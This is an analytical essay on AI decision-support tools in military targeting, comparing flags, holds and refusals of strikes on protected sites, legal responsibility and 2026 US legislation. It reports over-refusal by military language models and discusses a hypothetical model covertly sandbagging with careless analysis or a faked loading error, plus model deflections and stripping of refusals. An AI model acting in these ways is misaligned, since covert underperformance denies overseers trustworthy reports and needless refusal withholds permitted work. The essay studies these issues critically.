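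A force could likewise send only flagged targets to a second analyst. At half an hour each, 59 flags would take about 30 hours, which four people could do in a day. The second analyst should identify the building without seeing the first analyst's answer. Before the Belgrade bombing, reviewers at European Command only compared two copies of the same coordinates, which matched.

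## Should a tool be able to hold or refuse a strike?

A second reviewer can prevent a mistake only if the strike waits for the answer. A flag doesn't delay the strike, and commanders reportedly bypassed the flags before the Minab strike. Researchers have proposed machines that would stop an attack themselves, but the best-known designs are for armed robots and guided weapons and would need adapting for software that only advises people.

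### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the "ethical governor" for armed robots that select their own targets. It is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that fire the weapon. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

The governor turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these statements with coded prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come mostly from the law of war, and one forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. The obligations come from the mission's orders and define what the robot has to attack. If an attack passes these rules, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least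 collateral damage. It blocks the attack if even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance.

Permission to fire = no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies AND the expected harm is acceptable

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain how people could override the governor's decision. Releasing a blocked attack takes two authorized people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, who each send a separate code. The screen first lists every rule the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator has to check them off one by one. The software then reports the override to higher authorities and to lawyers. But one operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor has permitted. Arkin and his colleagues also suggest leaving out the override that releases fire,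 so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

The team's small published test covered a companion program that briefs operators on the rules before a mission and would also manage overrides. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, one based on a real decision in 2006 not to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The program displayed the right rules both times, but the test didn't measure whether people make better decisions with it.

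The governor also depends on correct information. If the database lists a school as a barracks and nothing else contradicts it, the governor treats the target as a barracks and does not apply its prohibition on striking schools.

### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider Arkin's approach too ambitious, because a machine that reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement can go wrong in many ways. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which would have a short, fixed list of things a weapon must not hit, such as protected symbols, protected locations and people who are surrendering. People would choose the target in the usual way. If the weapon then detected something on the list that planners hadn't expected, it would abandon the attack, follow a preset failsafe and keep a log for later review.

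The weapon refuses only when a protected site is "unexpected", which largely takes the place of an override. If planners already know about a marked clinic and have decided that the attack is lawful, the weapon doesn't block it. Galliott and Scholz describe no way for a person to overrule the weapon after launch, so it can refuse a strike. But the refusal stops only one shot, and the commander can check the target and fire again.

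The Kunduz hospital strike supports this design, because a fire-control system with its own stored copy of the no-strike list could have refused to fire at the hospital's coordinates, even without a data link. The design would have been less useful at Minab, where the school was missing from the official records, so the missile would have had to recognize it as a school by sight in the last moments of flight.

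### Why stop the strike instead of warning about it?

A tool that can only stop strikes can't bomb a school by mistake. If it wrongly stops an attack on a barracks, the barracks will usually still be there after someone has checked, but a missile strike can't be undone. This argument fits minimally-just AI better than Arkin's whole system, in which the mission's orders can oblige the robot to fire. An error in a coded obligation could therefore contribute to a wrongful attack.

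The other argument is that people often dismiss warnings when they can, as doctors do with drug alerts. A hold stops the strike from going ahead if they do nothing, which is the easiest response.

But a tool that can't start a strike can still get people killed if it delays an attack on someone who is about to kill them.

### What does a false hold cost?

David Deptula, the retired general who regrets the missed shot at Mullah Omar, has other examples of harmful delay. Early in the Afghan war, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb. In 2015, planners working on the campaign against the Islamic State in Syria told him that approving a target could take more than 45 days. Soldiers under fire may need a strike in less than a minute.

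The public evidence about the harm from delaying a strike is mostly anecdotal, and some of it suggests that officers can overestimate that harm as well as underestimate it. Houston Cantwell's decision not to bomb an Afghan town meant a wait of only 15 minutes. At Kunduz, headquarters staff thought the strike was urgent, although the crew saw no hostile activity at the building.

A rough formula shows when a hold saves lives on balance:

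Break-even cost of a false hold = (P × R × H) ÷ (1 − P)

P is the chance that a held target is protected, R is the chance that the reviewer recognizes this, and H is the number of people a mistaken strike would kill. The result is the number of deaths an average false hold would have to cause before holding did more harm than good.

Suppose that 15 percent of held targets are protected, as with the sensitive check in the earlier example. If the reviewer recognizes 80 percent of them and a mistaken strike would kill 100 people, the break-even point is about 14 deaths per false hold. Delaying the bombing of a quiet barracks by half an hour will almost never cause that many deaths. If only 1 percent of held targets are protected, the break-even point falls to 0.8 deaths per false hold, and a half-hour hold on a mortar that is shelling a platoon, or on a launcher aimed at a city, could easily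 cause more than that.

This counts all lives equally and ignores the target's military value, so no commander would decide by it alone. Still, it suggests that whether a tool holds a strike should depend on both the strength of the evidence and the urgency of the target. If the tool has only a vague warning about a mobile launcher, it should probably flag the concern without holding the strike.

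### Objections from commanders

Commanders answer for their attacks, so a machine that can stop them seems to separate authority from responsibility. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*) that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But armed forces already make commanders wait for other people. The old casualty limits did this, and normally only the regional commander or a representative can take a site off the no-strike list. If a senior commander writes the hold and a named officer can release it, the hold is an order like any other. The objection still applies to a refusal that nobody in the force can lift.

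Speed is a more practical problem. Michael Kurilla, the previous head of Central Command, says the command built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". If every doubtful target had to wait for a reviewer, much of that speed could disappear. The best reply is that planners know about most fixed targets long before the aircraft take off, so a tool can hold them days ahead, when waiting would barely slow the operation. For targets that appear during an operation, the person who can release the hold has to be on duty and within reach.

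Deptula goes further, arguing that such tools would not suit a war with China. This is partly because there would be thousands of targets or more a day, and partly because many would be far from civilians, such as an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait or a rocket-force commander in a deeply buried bunker.

If Deptula is right about where the targets are, though, the tools would seldom interfere, because a search around a warship would find no schools. If a force had 10,000 targets a day and the tool held 2 percent of them, the 200 holds would take 100 hours at half an hour each, or a day's work for about 13 people. A defense official who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine also disagreed with Deptula about the risk, saying that fighting at speed puts civilians in much more danger and that Chinese jamming and spoofing could send weapons into civilian areas.

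Jamming could also leave holds in place by cutting a force off from its reviewers. The force would need to let a local commander release holds when the link fails, and to record each release for later review. That weakens the safeguard in conditions where mistakes are likely, but if the force couldn't fire without a working connection, its enemies would have an obvious reason to jam it.

### What if the enemy fakes a protected site?

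An enemy who knows that a tool stops strikes on sites marked with a red cross has a reason to paint one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that misusing the emblem is illegal, that armies can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that surveillance could detect new emblems. They add that their weapon would react only to an emblem planners didn't expect.

That last reply helps with old fakes but not with new ones. If the enemy paints the cross on a roof an hour before the attack, the cross is unexpected, so the weapon turns away. A hold deals with this better because a person can look at yesterday's picture of the roof, see no cross, and release the strike.

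The enemy could also try to fool the image recognition. Galliott and Scholz describe one experiment in which a program read every altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, and another in which a different kind of program recognized the stop signs every time. They want the code and training images to be public so that outsiders can find such weaknesses. This would also help the enemy look for them, but an army that keeps its software secret may discover them only in battle.

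With little effort, an adversary might label hundreds of warehouses as kindergartens on a public map to overload reviewers with false alerts. To limit this, a tool could hold a strike only when the evidence of a protected site comes from a verified source or from two independent ones, and otherwise flag the possible site without holding the strike.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Perhaps the most political objection is that a tool able to hold or refuse a strike would let a private company decide what a state's armed forces may lawfully do. This issue led to a dispute in 2026, but over autonomous weapons and surveillance, not warnings about protected sites.

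American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

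At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Three days later, and one day before the Minab strike, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

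The courts have disagreed. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though it said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

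On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Anthropic's limits would not have protected the Minab school. People approved that strike, so the ban on autonomous warfare didn't cover it. The limits were also purely contractual, and the California court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. A monitor in the military version scored the risk of users' requests, but it couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

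When the supplier's rule conflicted with the government's wishes in this dispute, the government removed the supplier, and it can presumably find another one without the rule. The government also had a fair complaint, since a force that depends on a company's software during a war shouldn't have to wonder whether the next version will behave differently. Judge Gregory Katsas made a similar point at the May hearing when he said that AI in three months would be "totally different" from today's.

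The best reply is that the armed forces, rather than the company, can control the hold. They can write the rule, choose who can release a hold and read the code, as they already choose the radius and data for Palantir's check. Companies could still refuse to sell a product for uses they think it can't handle safely. Senator Mark Kelly would prefer elected officials to settle the wider question. In March he told a hearing that Congress had set no clear framework for AI in lethal operations, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*.

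### What do military language models refuse?

Language models already refuse some military requests, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with protecting schools. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, tested 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and a model might treat as unsafe. The public models flatly refused between 26 and 98 percent of them.

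The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, so these rates don't describe ordinary military work. Models refused very few of the law-of-war questions in *ARMOR 2025*. But soldiers need to ask about explosives and terrorist tactics, and a model that won't answer can put them in danger. Civilian agencies have also had trouble with refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

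Such refusals depend on the subject of a question, not on evidence about a particular building. A model might refuse to explain a bomb's fuze to a soldier who has to disarm it, but help plan an attack on a building described as a barracks that is actually full of children, because nothing in the request looks unusual.

Anyone who controls a model can also easily remove its refusals. When FitzGerald and colleagues altered one of their own military models, the share of questions it answered rose from 3 to 69.5 percent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. They argue that military models should never refuse.

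That goal is compatible with holding strikes if the hold is outside the language model. The model can answer every question and report what it finds about the building, while ordinary workflow software keeps the target from moving forward until someone releases it. Officers can read and test a rule in that software, but they can't do the same with a model's learned tendency, which may also change with the next version.

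### Why an objection has to be open

A model might also secretly resist a task by doing weaker work than it could. Arkin and colleagues required their system to explain its actions, including any refusal to act, and a tool that advises on targets needs the same rule.

Suppose a model finds signs of a school at a proposed target but, instead of reporting them, returns a careless analysis or a false loading error for the images. The officer may give the job to another program, which could miss the school. Nobody would know to check the building. If it is actually a barracks, nobody could correct the model's mistake either.

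Officers who suspect that a tool sometimes does bad work on purpose have reason to doubt even its correct warnings about other targets. The appeals court's majority had a similar fear, that Anthropic might alter a model so that it wouldn't do certain jobs. An open hold avoids this problem because everyone can see that the work has stopped, and why.

FitzGerald and colleagues counted "deflections", in which a model gives a vague reply or changes the subject instead of answering or refusing. The model that deflected most did so on 21 percent of the veterans' questions. An officer in a hurry could mistake a vague paragraph about a building for a finding that there is no problem with striking it.

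A force could test for hidden resistance by giving a tool pairs of equally difficult target folders, where one folder in each pair contains hints that the site may be a school. The tool should do the rest of the analysis equally well for both and state its objection separately. If the maps or weapon calculations are worse for the folder with the hints, the tool isn't fit for use, even if its objection is correct.

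### A hold or a refusal?

In the earlier example, a sensitive check flagged nine of ten protected sites and about 50 legitimate targets. The table shows what might happen next if officers dismiss four in ten correct flags and all the false ones, and if a second reviewer recognizes eight of the nine protected sites but wrongly blocks two legitimate targets. All the numbers are invented.

| Response to a match | Protected sites struck | Legitimate targets dropped |
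|---|---|---|
| Flag | About 5 | 0 |
| Hold, with a second reviewer | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal that everyone obeys | 1 | 50 |
| Refusal, but commanders strike half of the refused targets by other means | 5 or 6 | 25 |

Refusal protects the most sites if everyone obeys it, but it gives up 50 legitimate targets to save one more site than a hold. Commanders who lose that many targets will probably look for another program or go back to paper. In the last row, they do this for half of the refused targets, and the result is no better for civilians than a flag. Refusal may be worse than a flag in practice, because work outside the system leaves a poorer record.

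The effect of a hold depends on who reviews it. If the reviewer releases every strike, as Peter Gersten's superior apparently did under the old casualty limits, a hold is only a delay. For this reason, Arkin and colleagues seem wrong to choose the operator's immediate superior, who usually has the same deadline and the same target folder. An analyst outside the command would be more independent.

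A commander who disagrees with the analyst should be able to appeal to a higher commander, who could release the strike in their own name and give written reasons. Arkin and colleagues' other requirements would suit this appeal process well. The person releasing the strike would have to go through each reason for the hold, and the software would immediately notify senior officers and lawyers.

A tool doesn't need to refuse a strike absolutely, even when the target is a verified hospital on the no-strike list. If the tool enforced the American rules for changing a site's status, it would hold the strike until a very senior official with the authority to change that status had done so.

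Once a weapon is in flight, there may be no time to ask anyone. If its seeker detects a red cross that nobody expected, breaking off by mistake is usually better than striking by mistake, since the commander can fire again. But a missile that turns away must still land somewhere, so planners would have to choose an empty place for it before launch.

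## Who is responsible after the tool has warned or stayed silent?

When a strike hits a school by mistake, at least four parties may be held responsible: the analyst who prepared or checked the target, the commander who approved it, the state whose forces fired, and the company that supplied the software. What the tool displayed, and who saw it, can affect whether the mistake counts as a crime.

### What a flag shows about a person's state of mind

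Suppose a commander approves bombing the site with the playground that was listed as a barracks, and it turns out to be an occupied school. A commander who knew this when approving the strike acted with knowledge. One who saw a serious chance that it was a school and took the risk without good reason was reckless. One who never considered the possibility, though a careful officer would have, was negligent.

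A flag can turn what would have been negligence into recklessness, because a commander who has read "Possible playground" can't claim to have been unaware of the possibility. But the software may record only that the notice was open for two seconds, which doesn't prove that the commander read or believed it. Dismissing a flag also isn't reckless if the commander had a good reason, such as footage from the previous night of soldiers in the yard.

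Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a grave breach, the most serious kind of violation, only if the attacker acts "wilfully". The Red Cross's 1987 commentary takes this to cover recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge", which the court's judges have interpreted as excluding recklessness. A commander who dismissed a strong flag for no reason could therefore be guilty under the first standard but not the second. Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the court when the war began, so a trial there over Minab is unlikely.

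American military law also covers some negligence, such as negligent dereliction of duty, but mistaken strikes rarely lead to a court-martial. The military disciplined 16 people after the Kunduz strike but charged none of them with a crime, and it punished nobody after the Kabul drone strike.

### Command responsibility and state responsibility

Commanders who approve a strike answer for it directly, like anyone else who takes part. "Command responsibility" has a narrower legal meaning and applies when subordinates commit crimes that the commander failed to prevent or punish. The Protocol's knowledge requirement is met if commanders had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The Rome Statute's standard is "should have known", which is close to negligence. A log of dismissed flags could be such information. If staff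 closed 600 flags in one night, their commander might have to explain why they didn't question this.

But a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If the officer who closed the flag made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, even if the commander ran the headquarters badly.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for violations. Lawyers still disagree about honest mistakes. Some say a state breaks the law whenever its forces target and bomb a civilian object. Others say it does so only if its forces knew the object was civilian or failed to take feasible precautions. A flag matters more on the second view because it is evidence that staff had something to check.

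States sometimes pay compensation without settling the legal question. The United States paid China $28 million for the embassy it bombed in Belgrade and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured. In 1996 it agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

### If the officer heeds the flag

Suppose the tool flags a target as a possible school, and the officer asks for newer images and tells the commander. If the images show pupils, the commander drops the target. If they show army trucks, the strike may go ahead, and the trucks may turn out to have been delivering desks to the school. The record of the check is then probably the best defense the officer and the commander could have. The state may still owe compensation. The supplier has little to answer for, since its tool correctly flagged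 the site.

The officer might also heed a mistaken flag and spare a real barracks, whose soldiers kill people the next day. The law of war doesn't punish this kind of caution, but the officer's career may suffer, and officers who expect that will heed fewer flags.

### If someone overrides it

An analyst who passes the flag on with a clear note has met their responsibility, even if the commander ignores it. If the analyst closes the flag unread and the commander never hears of it, the analyst is more to blame than the commander, unless the commander knew that staff were closing flags unread or gave them no time to read them.

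It is harder to judge a commander who bypasses all the alerts at once, as senior commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. In the earlier example of 600 alerts about old intelligence, the commander could be almost certain that a few of the sites were protected, even though the chance for each site was less than 1 percent. Criminal courts normally judge a particular attack, and a 1 percent risk may look ordinary in war. But bypassing the alerts was a single decision, and its predictable result was several attacks on protected sites. International courts do not appear to have settled how to treat this kind of statistical knowledge. Judging the decision as a whole seems better when a large force could have checked all 600 sites in a day.

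The state is in a weak position if its own software warned its staff to check the site. The supplier can point out that its tool gave a warning, but that argument is less convincing if the tool let users dismiss hundreds of alerts with one click.

### If the tool gives no flag

Whether the tool searched for a school and missed it or never searched at all, the officer can say that nothing on the screen suggested a school. Someone who honestly believes that a building is a barracks generally lacks the intent for a war crime, even if the belief was careless. The tool's silence therefore protects individual officers from the most serious charges, although they can still face discipline if a playground was clearly visible in their own images.

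The commander can more reasonably rely on the tool if it has done well in tests. The state chose the tool, the data and the search radius, so it can't shift its responsibility to the company.

Victims would find it hard to sue the supplier in the United States. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the Vincennes's combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected the whole case in 1992 because the law bars claims arising from combat. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also shields contractors from some claims about faulty designs, provided the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. A supplier that knows its tool misses schools therefore has a legal reason to tell the Pentagon. If it hides this, the government may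 be able to sue, but that suit would not compensate the children's families.

A targeting tool may also have several suppliers. In a sworn statement in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Just Security. If one company's model summarizes the reports, another's software displays the target, and a third provides the images, each can blame the others for missing a school.

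### If the flag never arrives

The 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the people who planned the strike, and no one has reported that the commanders knew about it. The analyst who wrote it knew that the site had changed but couldn't have known about a strike seven years later. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind in one person, which can't be created by combining what two people knew separately.

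State responsibility suits this case much better. The analyst and the commanders all worked for the United States, which as a whole had the information it needed. The state also decides whether its databases exchange data. A senior official who knew about the missing connection and did nothing may deserve blame, but it would be very hard to prove a crime from a budget decision made years before the strike. The supplier's share of the responsibility depends on whether anyone had hired it to connect the systems.

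### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine is pointless. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007 and argued that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.

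The responsibility gap is narrower for decision support tools because a person decides whether to approve the target. That person can know that a ten-year-old database entry may be wrong without understanding neural networks. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that people who rely too much on such tools can end up passively approving what the system recommends.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified a different danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame, even if the operator had little control, and this protects the system and those who built it.

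In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been streaming a television show and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the company's own system was driving.

A targeting officer who closes a correct flag could end up in the same position. The officer may have had 59 flags to clear before a deadline someone else set, using a database nobody had maintained. Investigators would find the officer's name in the log beside the fatal decision, but the log might not name the people who set the deadline and neglected the database.

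### Does a log make responsibility clearer?

Supporters of logging objections argue that a log shows who knew what, and when. After the Belgrade bombing, the officer who had called Naples and the officers in Europe remembered the conversation differently. A written objection would have recorded what he said and who decided to go ahead.

People can also be more careful when they know they will have to answer for a decision. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some students in a simulated cockpit that they would have to justify their performance. Students who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors from relying on the computer. Those who had to account for other things, such as their response time, did not improve in the same way. Naming a responsible commander may therefore not lead to more care if that commander answers mainly for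 the number of targets struck.

Critics fear that a log will let people say the machine cleared the target, and this is a real danger when the tool gave no flag. A log entry such as "Collateral check complete, no concerns" looks like someone's decision, although it may mean only that a program found no match in one old database. The commander can point to the check, the analyst can say their only task was to run it, and the supplier can say its software never approves targets.

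The supporters seem right about objections, and the critics seem right about silence. When the tool objects, someone must deal with the fact it raises, and that person's name is recorded with the reply. A record of silence provides neither a fact to deal with nor a named reply unless it also shows what the tool checked.

The log should also protect the officer from unfair blame. If it records the deadline, the number of other files waiting and any order to bypass alerts, investigators can see that the officer had 40 seconds and was following instructions. Someone outside the command, such as an inspector general, should keep a copy. Central Command reportedly locked away what investigators had learned about Minab, and it could have done the same with a log.

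### Flagging everything, or recording nothing

A supplier that is blamed for every missed school, but not for false alarms, has a reason to flag too much. In the earlier example, a sensitive check flagged about 59 of 1,000 targets and missed one protected site. A tool that flagged all 1,000 would miss none, and the supplier could always say that it had warned the user. Staff would need 500 hours to clear the flags instead of about 30, at half an hour each, and couldn't use them to identify which targets were more likely to be protected. Buyers can discourage this by testing the tool on prepared target folders and paying for a high catch rate only if false flags stay below a limit.

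Officers may have the opposite incentive if a written objection can later prove that they were reckless. They may prefer to discuss doubts by phone, turn off optional checks, or choose a tool that keeps no log. Doing so isn't always a defense, because American criminal courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. It is less clear how far international courts would do the same.

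Forces could reduce the incentive to leave doubts unrecorded by treating a logged doubt as evidence of care and a missing log as a breach of duty. Similarly, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a US safety program can often avoid a penalty. A force could protect honest reports in the same way and still punish people who knowingly attack civilians or falsify records.

### Do groups feel less responsible?

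A second reviewer may add less than a force expects, particularly if both reviewers assume that the other one, or the computer, is watching for problems. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Skitka and colleagues later found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit made about as many automation errors as people working alone.

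Something similar happens among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, it traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but teams did better with a named safety lead or when a coordinator published a safety specification.

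If armed forces use teams of agents to prepare target folders, they should probably make one agent responsible for looking for protected sites, and test whether it does so, instead of hoping that every agent will.

This result is weak evidence about military staffs. An agent has no rank or career to protect and can't face a court-martial. An officer may stay silent because a general is impatient, or speak up because of training and conscience, and the experiments had no equivalent of these influences. The agents were also working on software and consulting tasks, so the result might not carry over to targeting even for agents. The finding that a named lead helps is consistent with the argument for a named human decider, but someone would have to test that on people.

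### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the members were responding to a concern that civilian deaths could leave the United States "legally and ethically exposed" if no identifiable person had made the decision.

The proposals most likely to become law are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails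 on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged lawmakers to put strong AI rules into the act. Congress had still not finished the bill by mid-November, and *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called for its passage on 17 November. Negotiators could therefore still drop any of the AI provisions.

The previous year's act did less. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required both a committee of senior officials to develop policy on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses.

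The Senate committee's version goes further than the other. It would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text draws heavily on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (2026), which would have officials verify, before development begins, that a system lets both analysts and commanders use their judgment. The Senate committee would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check the systems, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

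Individual senators have proposed other safeguards. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would name an accountable commander, "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed" to the attack. Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) covers high-risk uses, including intelligence support for lethal targeting. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require new tests of autonomous weapons after any significant software update.

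| Proposal | Where it appears | What it might have changed at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Named commander | Schiff's bill; the Senate committee's version requires a clear chain of command but, in Just Security's account, not a name for each strike | Investigators would have known from the start who had to answer for the strike |
| Retained records | Schiff's and Kelly's bills, and the Senate committee's version | The file might have shown who bypassed the alerts and why |
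| Extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs | Gillibrand's bill | A reviewer might have seen the entry if the tool had treated old intelligence as uncertain |
| Training to question, override or switch off AI outputs | The Senate committee's version | Little, if commanders ordered staff to bypass the alerts |
| Incident reports | Both versions of the act; the Senate committee's also covers near misses | Earlier mistakes with old entries might have come to light |

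The rule on named commanders in Schiff's bill is weaker than it sounds, because the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system could be named for a whole "class of engagements". In a campaign with 1,000 strikes a day, one general might be responsible for all of them, including hundreds the general had never looked at. It would be better to also name the person who decided on each flagged target.

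Extra review also has a gap, because a tool that reads "barracks" in a database may report it with complete confidence, and nothing would mark the output as uncertain. Just Security points out that most of the reporting rules concern technical failures, while few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a machine. If a tool correctly warned that its data were old and a commander ignored the warning, the software would not have failed, so there might be no incident to report.

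Some of the proposals might not cover a tool like Maven. Schiff's requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which may or may not include software that suggests targets but doesn't fire. The House version would have the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons policy to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, called this a "big change" and argued that the many experts involved in ordinary planning act as a check on it, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favors oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improves. A separate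 House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would place any use of force involving an AI-enabled system under "human command responsibility", with some exceptions.

### Would any of this require warnings about protected sites?

The Senate bills and both versions of the act apparently don't require a targeting tool to warn about a possible school or hospital. Just Security's comparison of them describes no such rule, and it finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an AI-specific assessment of civilian harm.

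Schiff's bill comes close in two places. It would require that operators receive prompt feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs", which could include a warning that an entry is old. The system would also have to require a separate review by the commander before any action likely to cause an "unintended engagement", which the bill defines to include damage to objects the operators did not mean to target. If a tool had evidence that a barracks was really a school, the review could work like a hold. But commanders would be reviewing their own operations, and the bill doesn't require the tool to look for schools.

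Just Security recommends testing how well target-development software identifies protected infrastructure and civilians. Congress could add such a test to the records and incident reports already in the Senate committee's version. It could also require staff to log every flag about a protected site, with the name of the person who resolved it.

### International proposals

Countries negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". That rules out blaming the software but doesn't help decide whether the analyst or the commander is responsible. A more practical 2023 political declaration, led by the United States, calls for military AI that defense personnel can audit and for training that reduces automation bias. It isn't legally binding. The Red Cross likewise wants such tools to support human judgment rather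 than replace it.

Blanchard and Bruun suggest three ways for governments to handle decision support tools: include them in the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no special approach. Including them in existing talks would avoid setting up a new forum. But a treaty written for autonomous weapons could easily leave out questions such as who must respond when a tool flags a site.

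Human Rights Watch proposed stronger measures before UN discussions in June 2026. It wants governments to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards, including systems whose outputs people can trace and explain. It also calls for accessible redress for victims, and warns that the licensing and contracting of military AI make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The proposed moratorium should not apply to a tool that only warns about schools, since its output is never the basis for an attack. But many programs both give warnings and inform targeting decisions, which would make such an exception hard to apply.
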